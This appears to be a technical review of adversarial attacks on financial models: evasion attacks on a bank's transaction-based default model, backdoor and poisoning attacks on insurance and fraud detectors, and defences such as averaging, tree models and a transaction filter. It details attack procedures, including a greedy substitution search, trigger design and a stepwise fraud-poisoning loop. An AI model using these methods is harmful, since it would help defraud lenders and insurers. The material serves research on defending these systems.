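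### The data and the rules

The dataset covers a year of anonymised transactions and records which clients defaulted on a loan. The Data Fusion Contest's rules, *Contest legeng*, define default as being at least 90 days behind on payments. About 4% of the clients defaulted, a share the organisers had raised above its original level to make the data easier to model. A model's PR-AUC would therefore be higher on this dataset than on the bank's own clients.

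The target was a GRU that predicts default from a client's last 300 transactions. The organisers trained it on 50,000 clients whose data the participants never saw, and it reached a ROC AUC of about 0.70.

Attackers could change the merchant code, the amount or both in up to ten transactions per client, as long as each amount stayed within the usual range for its code. They could not add or delete transactions or change dates or currencies. These limits were meant to keep the histories plausible, because banks often have models that detect and ignore fake transactions. But attackers could change transactions anywhere in the history, so the rules represent an attack by an insider rather than by a client.

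The two test sets used in the tournaments had only 3,552 and 3,467 clients, with about 140 defaulters each. With so few defaulters, chance can easily move a model's ROC AUC by 0.02 or 0.03, so a gap of that size between two models is weak evidence that one is better. Comparing one model before and after an attack is more reliable because the clients are the same.

### Breaking a model that the attacker can inspect

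In the opening phase, attackers received the GRU with all its parameters. The organisers supplied a crude baseline attack that copied the last ten transactions of a very typical defaulter into the histories of reliable clients, and those of a very typical reliable client into the histories of defaulters. It left the model's ROC AUC at about 0.69. The 58 participants submitted 649 solutions, and the best lowered the ROC AUC to about 0.25. Most of that drop took about two weeks.

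A ROC AUC of 0.25 means that the model scores a reliable borrower as riskier than a defaulter in three out of four possible pairs. A lender who approved the applicants with the lowest scores would do worse than one who chose at random. The scores still contain information, because reversing the ranking would give a ROC AUC of 0.75.

The attackers did not know which clients had defaulted, but they could lower the GRU's high scores and raise its low ones. Perfectly reversing its ranking would turn its ROC AUC of 0.69 into 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. The best entry went below that, so its creator could probably predict defaults better than the GRU. An attacker guided by a model with a ROC AUC of 0.74, which several defenders achieved, could reduce the GRU's ROC AUC to 0.26.

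As in the append-only experiments, the measure includes changes that no borrower would want, because half of the damage comes from making reliable clients look risky. If only future defaulters lowered their own scores, the ROC AUC could in principle fall to zero, but the ranking might hardly change if every applicant lowered their score equally well. The competition's figures therefore measure how easily ten changes can move the model's scores, and are a poor estimate of what a lender would lose to cheating applicants.

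### The greedy search

Most of the strong attacks used a greedy search, which repeatedly makes the best single change it can find. Suppose an attacker wants to lower a client's default score of 0.62. The attacker tries replacing a cash withdrawal with a grocery purchase, which gives 0.57, and replacing a drug-store purchase with a hotel bill, which gives 0.49. The attacker keeps the hotel bill and starts the next round from the altered history. After ten rounds, the attacker has made all the changes allowed.

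With 300 positions and about 1,000 merchant codes, an attacker has about 300,000 single substitutions to choose from, even before choosing an amount. Zaytsev and colleagues tried 1,000 candidates per round, running the model 10,000 times per client, which takes very little compute on a copy of the model. The search can miss two changes that work only together. Dudin's version, a variation on Sampling Fool, drew 10,000 candidates per round and kept the best 100, which makes such misses less likely.

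The search needs only the model's scores, so it works on trees as well as networks. To prepare for targets he could not see, Dudin randomly chose either the GRU or a collection of 100 boosted-tree models to guide it. Each tree model was trained on a different subset of features and predicted default much less well than the GRU, but according to the paper this did not weaken the attack. In the later experiments, the embedding-space gradient attack was stronger against the GRU itself, cutting its ROC AUC to 0.33, compared with 0.40 for greedy search.

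### Unseen attacks against unseen defences

The ten best teams from each track went on to the tournaments, which decided all the prize money. Each team entered two solutions, so 20 attacks were tested against 20 defended models in 400 matches. The attackers had 24 hours to alter a new set of histories and could not query the models that would score them.

The damage was far smaller. Zaytsev and colleagues found that attacks lowered ROC AUC by about 0.05 on average, but this figure fits the strongest attackers better than the typical one. On the final leaderboard of the Data Fusion Contest, Dudin's attack lowered it by an average of 0.057 and the tenth-placed team's by 0.017. The mean for the ten teams was 0.033, even though the leaderboard counted only the better of each team's two solutions.

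For defenders, the score was the harmonic mean of the ROC AUC on clean data, C, and on attacked data, A:

H = 2 / (1/C + 1/A)

One boosted-tree model in the later experiments had a ROC AUC of 0.7415 on clean data and 0.3783 under attack. Its score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 / (1/0.7415 + 1/0.3783) = 0.50, the same as for a model that gave every client a random number. The ordinary average would be 0.56. The best defended model had 0.7529 on clean data and 0.7157 under the same attack, for a score of 0.73. The harmonic mean stops a team from making up for a collapse under attack with good results on clean data. But it also gives attacked histories as much weight as clean ones, which is too much for a bank where only one client in a thousand cheats.

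In the opening phase, 42 participants defended only against the organisers' baseline attack, and the best defence scored 0.72. In the final tournament, the winner scored 0.6995 and the tenth team 0.6145. The winner's average score over clean and attacked data was therefore about the same as the original GRU's score on clean data.

### How the defences worked

The organisers' baseline defence runs the GRU on nine random subsamples, each containing 90% of the client's transactions, and averages the scores. Each subsample still contains nine of the ten altered transactions on average, so dropping transactions cannot explain much of the protection. The defence also shuffles the order, which is probably more important because changes placed where the GRU is most sensitive lose their effect when moved elsewhere. *E.T.-RNN* (2019), a study of recurrent networks for loan applications, had already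 tried both dropping and shuffling transactions.

Most defenders replaced the network with boosted trees. The trees used summaries of each client's transaction history, mainly the mean and sum of the amounts for each merchant code. Zaytsev and colleagues tested a version with 400 such features. Participants had labels for only 7,080 clients, about 280 of them defaulters, so defenders trained the trees to reproduce the scores of the averaged GRU, a technique called distillation.

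The winning defence team also trained trees only on features that the attack could not change, which under the competition's rules were little more than dates and currencies. The team combined three of these restricted models with two ordinary ones and gave the restricted models three-quarters of the total weight.

The same team built a transaction filter, a boosted-tree classifier that takes one transaction at a time and estimates whether an attacker has altered it. The bank deletes the suspicious transactions and scores the client on the rest. The bank can therefore still score every client, unlike with the detector of Fursov and colleagues, which classifies a whole history.

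### Which attacks broke which models

Zaytsev and colleagues then ran each attack against each defended model. The column headings below name the model the attacker used to prepare the changes, and the figures are ROC AUC.

| Defended model | No attack | Random changes | Greedy, GRU | Gradient, GRU | Greedy, trees | Greedy, other trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.704 | 0.701 | 0.396 | 0.334 | 0.692 | 0.688 |
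| GRU, averaged | 0.713 | 0.719 | 0.705 | 0.713 | 0.711 | 0.713 |
| Boosted trees | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.741 | 0.378 | 0.604 |
| Two boosted models | 0.743 | 0.738 | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.425 | 0.701 |
| Five, three restricted | 0.752 | 0.746 | 0.747 | 0.754 | 0.535 | 0.725 |
| Boosted models with filter | 0.753 | 0.746 | 0.756 | 0.752 | 0.716 | 0.751 |

"Trees" is the single model in the third row, and "other trees" is a varied collection of the kind Dudin used. The paper also reports attacks guided by both a network and trees, but some of those figures seem to be swapped, so this section omits them.

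Ten random changes never lowered a model's score by more than 0.015, so the large drops were due to the attacker's choice of changes. Most attacks prepared on a different kind of model from the one they targeted did little more harm than random changes.

The mixtures of two and five models both contain the trees on which the attacker prepared the changes, so their low figures are not evidence of transfer. The attack could not affect the models that held three-quarters of the five-model mixture's weight, yet the mixture's ROC AUC fell to 0.535. A model built only on unchangeable features had a ROC AUC of 0.688, which no attack within the rules could have lowered. In this match, the vulnerable quarter made the mixture perform worse than that model.

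Restricting the features lowers performance on clean data, to 0.688 compared with about 0.75 for the best models. On the half of the test clients reserved for the final ranking, the restricted model scored only 0.631. The guarantee would also be weaker outside the competition, because clients choose the dates of new purchases and can choose the currency.

The researchers repeated the greedy attacks on a churn dataset, where histories average 100 transactions and nearly half the clients leave. These are the results with five changes:

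| Defended model | No attack | Greedy, GRU | Greedy, trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.767 | 0.335 | 0.712 |
| GRU, averaged | 0.764 | 0.593 | 0.718 |
| Boosted trees | 0.823 | 0.764 | 0.338 |
| Boosted mixture | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.715 |
| Boosted mixture with filter | 0.799 | 0.797 | 0.776 |

Averaging had seemed almost invulnerable on the default data but lost 0.17 here to an attack prepared on the plain GRU. Even on the default data, it was never tested against a greedy search guided by the averaged scores, so its good results there may partly reflect weak attacks. The individual figures also need some caution, because Zaytsev and colleagues reported 0.585 for the boosted mixture under the attack on trees in an earlier version of the paper and 0.715 in the later one.

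### Recurrent networks or boosted trees?

On clean data, the boosted trees beat the GRU by 0.04 on default and 0.06 on churn. Shuffling the transactions and averaging also slightly improved the GRU's predictions, and Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that a model can safely ignore transaction order.

This may hold for their data, but other comparisons have had different results. Clements (2020), at American Express, reported in *Sequential Deep Learning for Credit Risk Monitoring with Tabular Financial Data* that a convolutional network applied to card histories outperformed the tree-based benchmark. In *EBES* (2024), a benchmark for event sequences, the three best methods all used GRUs. *TAPES* (Zuo, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared trees on aggregated features with several sequence models on five public benchmarks. The paper's own network, pretrained to predict properties of the next transaction,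 ranked first on four.

Other evidence also favours the trees. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) examined the instalment records of 291,643 clients of the lender Home Credit. Hand-made summaries of payment timing improved the default predictions, but features from a recurrent network added nothing measurable, although the same kind of features had succeeded on American Express data. Part of the reason seems to be that the Home Credit histories are short, which gives a recurrent network little to learn from.

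The competition had few labelled clients, and skilled participants could design good summaries for the task. Both conditions favour trees. Zaytsev and colleagues attached the same conditions to their claim in the earlier version of their paper. For a bank with millions of histories, a network might well predict better.

The claim that trees resist attacks better has weaker support. When the attacker prepared the changes on the model under test, the trees fell to 0.378 and the GRU to 0.334 on default, while on churn the trees fell to 0.338 and the GRU to 0.335. The trees have a slightly higher average over all the attacks in the paper, but that average depends on how many attacks targeted each kind of model. The trees were protected in the tournament mainly because many attackers had prepared for other models.

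### Is secrecy the best defence?

Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that concealing the model is the most effective defence. In the opening phase, attackers had full access to an undefended GRU and caused a fall of 0.44. In the tournaments, they lacked that access, and the best attack caused a fall of 0.057. However, they were also attacking models that the ten best defence teams had spent weeks strengthening, so some of the improvement must be due to those teams' work.

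In the table of attacks and defences, attacks prepared on trees lowered the ROC AUC of the plain, unprotected GRU only from 0.704 to 0.688 at worst. Keeping a model secret can therefore be enough protection when the attacker guesses the wrong kind of model. But boosted trees are an obvious guess for a bank. Attacks prepared on other boosted trees lowered the single tree model's ROC AUC from 0.742 to 0.604, even though the attacker had not seen that model.

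The tournament attackers also had a single attempt and received no feedback, whereas a payment fraudster learns from every accepted or declined payment. *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that fraudsters will always find the weak points of a fixed detector. Its system, GAMER, varies at random which features it uses, so a fraudster may pay to falsify a feature that the detector then doesn't use. GAMER sets the probabilities for this random choice by solving a game between the bank and the fraudster that accounts for the cost of falsifying each feature and the fraudster's potential gain.

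Tan and colleagues tested GAMER on transactions from a large online payment company, including real attacks that had doubled the company's loss rate in January 2023. Over two months, GAMER raised the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) by an average of 67.5% compared with established robustness methods. The result shows that a defence can work without depending on secrecy. But payment fraud differs from loan default, and a lender may have trouble explaining a refusal based on randomly chosen features.

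A leak would also end the secrecy, and Zaytsev and colleagues estimate from the competition that attackers could then break the model completely in about two weeks. That estimate comes from dozens of participants who were still developing their methods, so an attacker who started from the published methods could be much faster. Secrecy is worth keeping because it costs a bank almost nothing, but the competition does not show that it is better than the alternatives.

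### How far can a bank trust the filter?

The model with the filter has the best record against attacks on both datasets. Its lowest ROC AUC, including under combined attacks, was 0.715 on the default data and 0.776 on churn. Zaytsev and colleagues report that the filter did not worsen predictions on clean data. On the half of the clients used for the final ranking, the filtered model scored 0.720 and the single tree model 0.728, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

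The filter's evaluation is limited by the attacks it used. The team trained the filter on a subset of the attacks and tested it on attacks of the same general kind, and none of the attackers took the filter into account. An attacker could do so with little extra work, because a greedy search already tries 1,000 substitutions per round and could discard those the filter would flag. The paper includes a variant of the search that makes more realistic substitutions, but that variant did not use the filter's output either.

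Evidence from other kinds of sequences suggests that an adaptive attack could do a lot of harm. In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to recognise altered time series, then designed attacks to mislead the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. They measured the error of both models as 1 minus the F1 score, so higher values are better for the attacker. The attack became much harder to detect, with the detector's error rising from 0.239 to 0.878, but lost only a little of its effect on the classifier, whose error fell from 0.861 to 0.744.

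Their data were six general time-series datasets rather than payment histories, and the attacker could compute gradients through the detector. A filter made of trees has no useful gradient, and the same approach worked poorly with a black-box attack that made random changes. But a greedy search needs no gradients, and an insider who can rewrite transactions might also have access to the filter. Zeng and colleagues also found that a simpler check, rejecting inputs with values unusually far from the average, was not a reliable defence.

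The missing experiment is a greedy search limited to substitutions that pass the filter, with the damage measured after one, three, five and ten changes. The filter is a real defence if such substitutions are rare or harmless, but if they are common, its protection could disappear, and the trees restricted to unchangeable features would be the safer choice. The trees' score of 0.688 is lower than the filtered model's worst result on the default data, but it holds against every attack the rules allow, including attacks by someone who knows exactly how the model works.

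## Backdoors in insurance models and bank transaction models

An insider who plants a backdoor tampers with the training data only once, rather than rewriting transactions for every client at decision time.

Insurers have particular reason to worry about backdoors because brokers and local branches supply many of their records. In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), from the German insurer Debeka and two nearby universities, tested such attacks on two insurance tasks.

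### Two datasets and four models

The first task is to predict how much a health-insurance client will claim. Each record has 12 fields, including age, body mass index (BMI), smoking, blood pressure, city, job and hereditary disease. The claims range from 1,122 to 63,770. After removing duplicates, Kühlem and colleagues had 13,904 of the original 15,000 records and used 11,123 of them for training.

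The second task is to detect fraudulent vehicle claims. Its dataset has 923 frauds and 14,497 other cases, with 32 mostly categorical fields. The training set has 12,335 records.

For each task, the team trained gradient-boosted trees and a deep neural network.

| Model | Performance before the attack |
|---|---|
| Health claims, boosted trees | average error 974 |
| Health claims, network | average error 548 |
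| Vehicle fraud, boosted trees | recall 95.7%, precision 12.1% |
| Vehicle fraud, network | recall 95.7%, precision 12.0% |

The two fraud models flag almost half of all claims. A flagged claim is therefore only about twice as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random.

Both datasets come from Kaggle, a website where users share data, and Kühlem and colleagues could not trace the original source of either. Earlier studies describe the vehicle data as real records released by an insurer. The health data look more doubtful because they contain over a thousand exact duplicates, which would be surprising in genuine records that include a person's weight, blood pressure and claim amount.

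### Choosing a trigger and planting it

For the health data, Kühlem and colleagues designed three triggers from ordinary field values:

| Trigger | Fixed fields |
|---|---|
| 1 | heart disease, lives in York, accountant |
| 2 | high blood pressure, lives in Minneapolis, diabetes |
| 3 | woman, weight 93, BMI 36, blood pressure 72, regular exercise |

Each trigger belongs to a template record that also sets the remaining fields. All three templates describe smokers, who tend to have high claims, but the attacker assigns each a claim of only 12,645. A model trained on such records may learn to predict a low claim whenever the trigger appears. A dishonest broker could then offer cheap premiums to clients who match the trigger and earn a bonus on the extra sales.

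In the first set of experiments, the team planted copies of the template. In the second, they kept the trigger but varied the other fields, changing numbers slightly and picking categories at random. Varied records are harder to spot. They also survive the removal of duplicates, whereas an insurer that cleans its data as Kühlem and colleagues did would reduce thirty copies of the template to one.

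The team measured success by the model's median prediction on 20 further records with the same trigger but different values elsewhere. A low median means the model has learned the trigger and not just memorised one person. They also tracked the prediction for the template and the model's performance on the ordinary test set. They ran the health experiments ten times, reporting the median run for the trees and the best-performing model for the network, whose results varied more.

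The vehicle experiments followed the same plan, with planted records labelled "not fraud". The first trigger used fields that a claimant can influence fairly easily. The second used very rare values, and the third was the second without the policy type and vehicle category. The attack succeeded when the fraud score fell below 0.5.

### A handful of records, or hundreds

On the health data, every trigger worked. A single planted record cut the prediction for that record roughly in half. The median prediction for the 20 further records also dropped quickly, though by less, because their predictions started lower.

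On the vehicle data, even the best trigger, the one with very rare values, needed hundreds of records to work reliably.

| Model | Copies of one record | Varied records |
|---|---|---|
| Health claims, boosted trees | strong effect after one record | works after a few records, but the template's score falls more slowly |
| Health claims, network | strong effect after one record | works after a few records |
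| Vehicle fraud, boosted trees | best trigger needs well over 200 | no trigger works, even with 1,000 |
| Vehicle fraud, network | best trigger needs 40 for the template, over 200 for other records | best trigger needs over 200 for the template and stays unreliable with 1,000 |

The best vehicle trigger owed most of its effect to the make of car, "Mecedes" (the dataset's spelling), which appears in only three training records. With a different make, the attack became much weaker. Kühlem and colleagues also wrote a program to search for more effective records based on the same triggers, but it found none that did much better.

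None of the attacks noticeably changed a model's performance on the ordinary test set, even when they added 1,000 records to the vehicle data, an increase of 8%. For the health models, the ordinary test set is a weak check for side effects. The dataset has 91 cities, 10 disease entries and 35 job titles, or 31,850 possible combinations, so hardly any of the 1,391 test records can contain the first trigger or come close to it. Testing the models on accountants in York who do not have heart disease would be more informative, because the predictions for them might have fallen too.

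### Why did the attack work on only one dataset?

Kühlem and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the data. The health records have fewer fields, and some of the influential categories have many rare values. A short trigger can therefore pick out a group with little training data. There are more than twice as many combinations of city, disease and job as there are records, so there may be no genuine record of an accountant in York with heart disease to offset the planted one.

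They also suspect that the fraud models resisted because the team had tuned them for high recall. The training settings support this, since each fraud had about 60 times the weight of a legitimate claim in the boosted trees and 16 times in the network. The planted records were labelled legitimate, so 200 of them carried about as much weight as three frauds in the trees and twelve in the network. This may be why the network was easier to attack.

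Their third explanation is network complexity. The health network has 52,291 parameters and the fraud network only 701. The health network's typical error was about 290 on its training records and about 2,100 on the validation set, so it had nearly memorised its training data. But shrinking the health network to 2,641 parameters did not weaken the attack, and enlarging the fraud network to 43,001 parameters made it only slightly more vulnerable.

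Complexity mattered more for the trees. Health models with fewer leaves per tree were more robust, and a highly complex fraud model was far easier to attack than the original. Raising only the limit on leaves in the fraud model, from 52 to 150, had no notable effect. This is not surprising, because each tree was trained on about a third of the records and every leaf had to contain at least 170 of them, so no tree could have as many as 40 leaves under either limit.

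The minimum leaf size probably explains much of the difference between the two tree models. In the health model, a leaf can hold as few as 27 records. If the model's prediction for a planted record is 20,000 too high and the errors of the other 26 records average zero, the planted record shifts the leaf's average error by about 740. The model applies 22.5% of that correction, about 167, before building the next tree. Over more than a hundred trees, these corrections can remove most of the error. The fraud model has far fewer trees, applies only 4% of each correction and requires six times as many records per leaf, so one planted record has almost no influence.

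Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* reports a similar result from a test on e-commerce fraud, where complex models were more vulnerable to backdoors and simple ones were more prone to attacks that reduce overall performance. An insurer could therefore limit how far one record can move a prediction, for example by requiring larger leaves, but it should check how much this reduces accuracy.

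### What can a policyholder misstate?

A backdoor is useless unless somebody can present the trigger. Kühlem and colleagues point out that applicants can shade their weight a little without raising suspicion, but a false age would make the contract ineffective. For the fields in the two datasets, a rough division looks like this:

| Field | Could a policyholder misstate it? | What can the insurer check? |
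|---|---|---|
| Exercise | easily | very little |
| Smoking | easily at first | medical tests and records |
| Weight and BMI | by a small amount | a medical examination |
| Disease, diabetes | by leaving out a diagnosis | medical records |
| Job title | within limits | proof of employment |
| Age, sex, city | with difficulty | identity documents, proof of address |
| Make, type and price of the vehicle | with difficulty | registration and valuation |
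| Fault and circumstances of an accident | to some extent | police reports, witnesses, the other driver's insurer |
| Past claims, time since the policy began | hardly at all | the insurer's own files |

By this division, the first health trigger is a poor choice for an individual applicant, because the insurer can verify the disease, the city and the job. It suits a broker better, because a broker can look for real clients who match it. But each trigger covers a small group, so Kühlem and colleagues expect an attacker would need several backdoors to make much money.

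Misstating a field at decision time is simpler because it requires no access to the training data. *Security evaluation of Deep Neural Networks and Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, an earlier conference abstract by the same team (Kühlem, Mauthe and colleagues, 2024), reports that changing one or a few influential fields can strongly affect both kinds of model, and that the attacker needs little knowledge of the system. The abstract contains no figures, but smoking and age had the most influence on the boosted trees' predictions on the health data. Smoking is therefore the obvious field to lie about and the one an insurer has most reason to verify.

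The abstract also covers label flipping, in which an attacker changes the labels of existing training records. Flipping a small fraction of labels could drastically reduce the model's overall performance. Kühlem and colleagues still consider the threat low, because the attacker would face major obstacles and gain little. That seems right for a client seeking cheap cover or a false payout, since making the model less accurate overall wouldn't particularly benefit that client.

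Later attacks on claims models are hard to find, and attacks on pricing models are even harder to find. *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection* (Pang and Li, 2025) reports that 99% of its attacks on fraud detectors succeeded without knowledge of the training data or the model's internals. The title refers to medical insurance, but data fields such as vehicle claim and incident severity suggest motor insurance. The public dataset has only 1,000 records.

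Pang and Li train a generator network to turn random numbers into records that a substitute model misclassifies. The method does not start from a particular false claim that someone wants paid. A high success rate therefore shows that the detectors accept many artificial records. Getting such records accepted is easier than disguising a given accident while keeping the fields that the insurer can verify. Some other studies that mention insurance test attacks on medical images, so an insurer can learn little from them about its tables of policies and claims. The evidence on insurance models thus comes from a few small public datasets, and the success rates are not reliable estimates for a working insurer.

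### Backdoors in payment histories

A backdoor trigger is easier to use against bank transaction models, because a client can add it to their own history by making a purchase. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues, 2023) used one or two rare merchant codes at the end of a history as triggers. One trigger makes the model predict the first class, and another makes it predict the second. The team added a trigger to 10% of the training histories and reversed their labels.

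The experiments covered three two-class tasks: churn, age group and marital status. The models were two kinds of LSTM, a CNN and a Transformer. None was a strong predictor, with accuracies between 55% and 64% on balanced data. Planting a backdoor by altering only the data failed in some runs, especially with the Transformer on churn and the CNN on churn and age group.

Ermilova and colleagues also considered an attacker who can replace the bank's model with a doctored one, which would require an insider or a dishonest software supplier. Their simplest version takes the clean model and changes only the embeddings of two rare merchant codes. Clients who never use those codes get the same score as before, so comparing the two models on these clients' histories cannot reveal the change.

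The next table shows how often the trigger made the model predict the opposite of the true label. The figures in brackets are the clean model's error rates, which are the rates to expect if the trigger had no effect.

| Task | LSTM | LSTM with attention | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 53% (45%) | 41% (38%) | 66% (37%) | 67% (36%) |
| Age group | 76% (42%) | 60% (37%) | 48% (37%) | 65% (36%) |
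| Marital status | 86% (37%) | 82% (37%) | 84% (38%) | 84% (37%) |

The backdoor worked well on marital status and unevenly on the rest. On churn, the CNN's 66% is far above the 37% expected if the backdoor had no effect, although Ermilova and colleagues describe the model as protected.

A more elaborate version has three output layers, or heads. If the detector head detects the trigger, the model uses the poisoned head's output. Otherwise, it uses the clean head's output. With a trigger of two codes, the poisoned head gave the attacker's label for 95% to 100% of clients, and the detector was about 99% accurate.

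This version is much easier to detect than a backdoor that changes two embeddings. On clean histories, its labels matched the original model's for 81% of clients on churn, 71% on age and 89% on marital status, so a bank that scored the same clients with both models would see many changed decisions. The bank might attribute the changes to ordinary retraining, but anyone who inspected the code would find two extra heads.

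Triggers that use popular merchant codes attract less attention but require more purchases. On churn, one or two purchases with rare codes were enough, compared with three or four for moderately common codes and four or five for popular ones. The trigger's position can also matter. On one dataset, the LSTM reacted to the trigger only at the end of the history, so any later purchase would have cancelled the effect.

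### Poisoning through regular retraining

An ordinary client or fraudster could not reverse a tenth of the labels. But banks retrain their fraud detectors on recent payments, and if the detector misses a fraud, the bank can add it to the next training set as a legitimate payment. A fraudster can therefore introduce a false label without access to the database.

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, simulated such an attack on online bank transfers. The attacker controls victims' accounts through stolen credentials or malware and can see their past transfers. The attack then repeats three steps:

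1. The attacker studies the victim's habits and designs transfers with plausible times and amounts.
2. A substitute model scores each transfer. If the score is too high, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again.
3. The attacker submits the transfers that pass and waits for the bank to retrain on those it has accepted.

In the next round, the attacker tries larger amounts, aiming to make the detector gradually accept larger thefts from the same victims. Within other limits, a cautious attacker raises the amounts by up to 75% per round and a greedy one by up to 175%. Starting from €200, the cautious attacker could reach €350 and then about €610. This is poisoning without a backdoor because the attack uses no trigger.

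The team used two datasets from an Italian bank, with about 584,000 and 471,000 legitimate transfers, and added artificial frauds. An attacker with complete knowledge of the detector stole up to a million euros from thirty victims without detection. When the attacker had partial or no knowledge, the bank detected between 55% and 91% of attacks, but the attacks still lasted up to a couple of months. The average theft ranged from about €42,000 to €388,000 depending on the setting.

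These sums are probably too high for a real bank. The simulation assumes that the bank protects a victim only after its own detector raises an alarm. Real customers check their balances and complain, which would stop the thefts and correct the labels. The headline totals also include money that the frauds would have earned without poisoning the detector.

As a defence, Paladini and colleagues altered random legitimate transfers to resemble the attacker's frauds, kept those that the detector missed, and added them to the training set with the correct label. When the attacker had limited knowledge, this sometimes stopped the attack completely and otherwise cut the average theft by 32% to 96%. Against an attacker who knew everything, including the defence, the reduction was 18% to 84%. One detector that learned from analysts' feedback benefited less and sometimes did worse. False alarms rose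 by 13% to 83%, which would be a serious burden for a team that already investigates many harmless payments.

An insurer that retrains a fraud detector on settled claims has the same weakness, because any false claim it pays is labelled honest in the training data. The vehicle experiments suggest that a fraud ring would need hundreds of such claims to plant a reliable trigger. A model that predicts claim amounts is harder to poison this way, because the insurer eventually learns the true costs. If a broker's clients get cheap cover through a backdoor and then claim as much as other smokers, retraining on their records will tend to weaken the backdoor.

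### Triggers that mix numbers and categories

Kühlem and colleagues chose their triggers by hand. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, developed a way to compute them for tables with both numbers and categories. Gradients cannot adjust a category directly, so CatBack first replaces each category with a number based on its frequency:

r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1)

Here c is the number of records in the category and c_max is the number in the most common one. The most common category gets 0, and very rare ones get values close to 1. A small offset separates categories that are equally common.

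Suppose that 5,000 loans are for debt consolidation, 3,000 for a car and 1,000 for a holiday, and that these purposes are encoded as 0, 0.40 and 0.80. If the trigger adds 0.5 to this field, a debt consolidation loan moves to 0.5 and becomes a car loan, the nearest real category. A car loan moves to 0.9 and becomes a holiday loan. A holiday loan stays unchanged because 0.80 is the maximum. The trigger adds the same amount to every record, so the altered value depends on the original one.

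The attacker trains a model on the converted table and uses its gradients to find a shift that pushes records towards the chosen label. A penalty keeps the altered values close to the most common ones, so they don't look odd. The attacker then applies the shift to a small share of the training records, changes their labels and converts the numbers back into categories.

On a bank-marketing dataset with six numerical and nine categorical fields, backdoor attacks that poisoned 2% of the records had success rates between 88% and 100% across four models. The success rate against XGBoost was 95% to 97%, although the attacker had prepared the trigger on a different model. Against Google's commercial AutoML service, trained on the same kind of poisoned data, the success rate was 97%, and the service gave no warning.

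A simple trigger with random valid values sometimes worked as well as CatBack's computed one. Against XGBoost on the bank-marketing data, the simple trigger succeeded 99.7% of the time, slightly more often than CatBack. CatBack was clearly better against neural networks, especially TabNet, where it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 73% for the simple trigger.

Tajalli and colleagues also report success rates near 100% on card-fraud data, but that dataset has no categorical fields, so it does not test mixed triggers. When the target label was "legitimate", which is what a fraudster wants, most success rates were about 99.86%. A model that ignored the trigger and caught four-fifths of the frauds would also label about 99.86% of all payments legitimate. Because the published measure counts every triggered record, not only frauds, the result is almost no evidence of whether a fraudster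 could use the backdoor. The near-perfect results for the label "fraud" do show that the models learned the trigger, but that outcome would not help a fraudster.

CatBack assumes that the attacker can read the whole training set and change labels. When the attacker had only a tenth of the data, the success rate on the bank-marketing task fell to between 52% and 83%. Changing labels may not be necessary. According to *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Pleiter and colleagues planted strong backdoors in Transformers and XGBoost, and one variant was a clean-label attack, which leaves labels unchanged and could be carried out by an outsider.

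### Which defences help?

Tajalli and colleagues tested four backdoor defences, all of which examine the internals of a neural network, and two general methods for detecting outliers. They adapted the defences to tabular data where necessary.

| Defence | Method | Result against CatBack |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | removes training records with unusual internal representations | failed in over 75% of cases |
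| Neural Cleanse | looks for a label that unusually small changes can produce | found no backdoor |
| Beatrix | looks for unusual correlations inside the network | found no backdoor |
| Fine-pruning | removes up to 90% of neurons in some layers, then retrains briefly | worked on some networks |
| Isolation Forest | looks for records that are easy to separate from the rest | found none of 520 planted census records |
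| DBSCAN | looks for records outside dense groups | found 94 of the 520, with 14,204 false alarms |

The effect of fine-pruning depended heavily on the network. On the bank-marketing data, it reduced the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 23% on FT-Transformer but left it at almost 100% on SAINT, another Transformer. Retraining after a change in the data had similarly uneven results. On the census data, the backdoor's success rate fell to 19% on TabNet but remained at 99% on SAINT. Retraining is therefore not a reliable way to remove a backdoor, and a fraudster can also use retraining to poison the model.

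The four backdoor defences in the table were designed for neural networks and do not carry over directly to boosted trees, which have no neurons to prune. For trees, checking the data matters more. Kühlem and colleagues recommend plausibility checks, including outlier detection, and dropping fields that would work well in a trigger but add little to the predictions. A range check would have caught their third health template, which describes a 74-year-old, because nobody in the original data is older than 64.

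A careful attacker would avoid that mistake but would still have to choose between rare and common values. Rare values allowed Kühlem and colleagues to plant a backdoor with very few records, though such records may stand out. CatBack stays close to common values and evades outlier detection, but its published tests poisoned at least 1% of the records, or about a hundred in the bank-marketing data. An insurer can make both approaches harder by recording which branch or broker supplied each record and limiting how many one source can add without review.

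Those source records would also let the insurer test for backdoors more directly, by retraining the model without one branch's data and comparing the two models' predictions for that branch's clients. If leaving out a few records doubled the expected claims of one narrow group, the insurer should review those records. Small tree models train quickly enough to repeat this for every branch. Local differences would cause some false alarms, and an attacker who spread the planted records over several branches might escape detection. The insurer would therefore need to try the test on data with known backdoors before relying on it.

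## Attacks on credit-scoring networks that must obey loan arithmetic

All borrowers supply part of their own loan application, but few can alter a lender's training data. Researchers have used loan records released by Lending Club, a US company that matched borrowers with investors, to measure how far changes to an application can distort a credit-scoring network's output.

The changed record still has to describe a possible loan. Take a loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month. For an amount P, a monthly rate r and n months, the instalment is

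P·r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

which gives 332.14. Suppose an attack raises the loan to 10,500 and leaves the instalment alone. The correct instalment would be 348.75, so no such loan can exist, and a simple check rejects the record before the model scores it. A researcher who counted this record as a successful attack would exaggerate the danger.

### Four kinds of constraint

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, prepared 1.22 million Lending Club loans for such tests. The model has to predict, at the time of application, whether the borrower will repay the loan or Lending Club will charge it off (write it off as a loss). About 20% of the loans were charged off. The team removed every field that a lender would learn only later, because such fields reveal the outcome.

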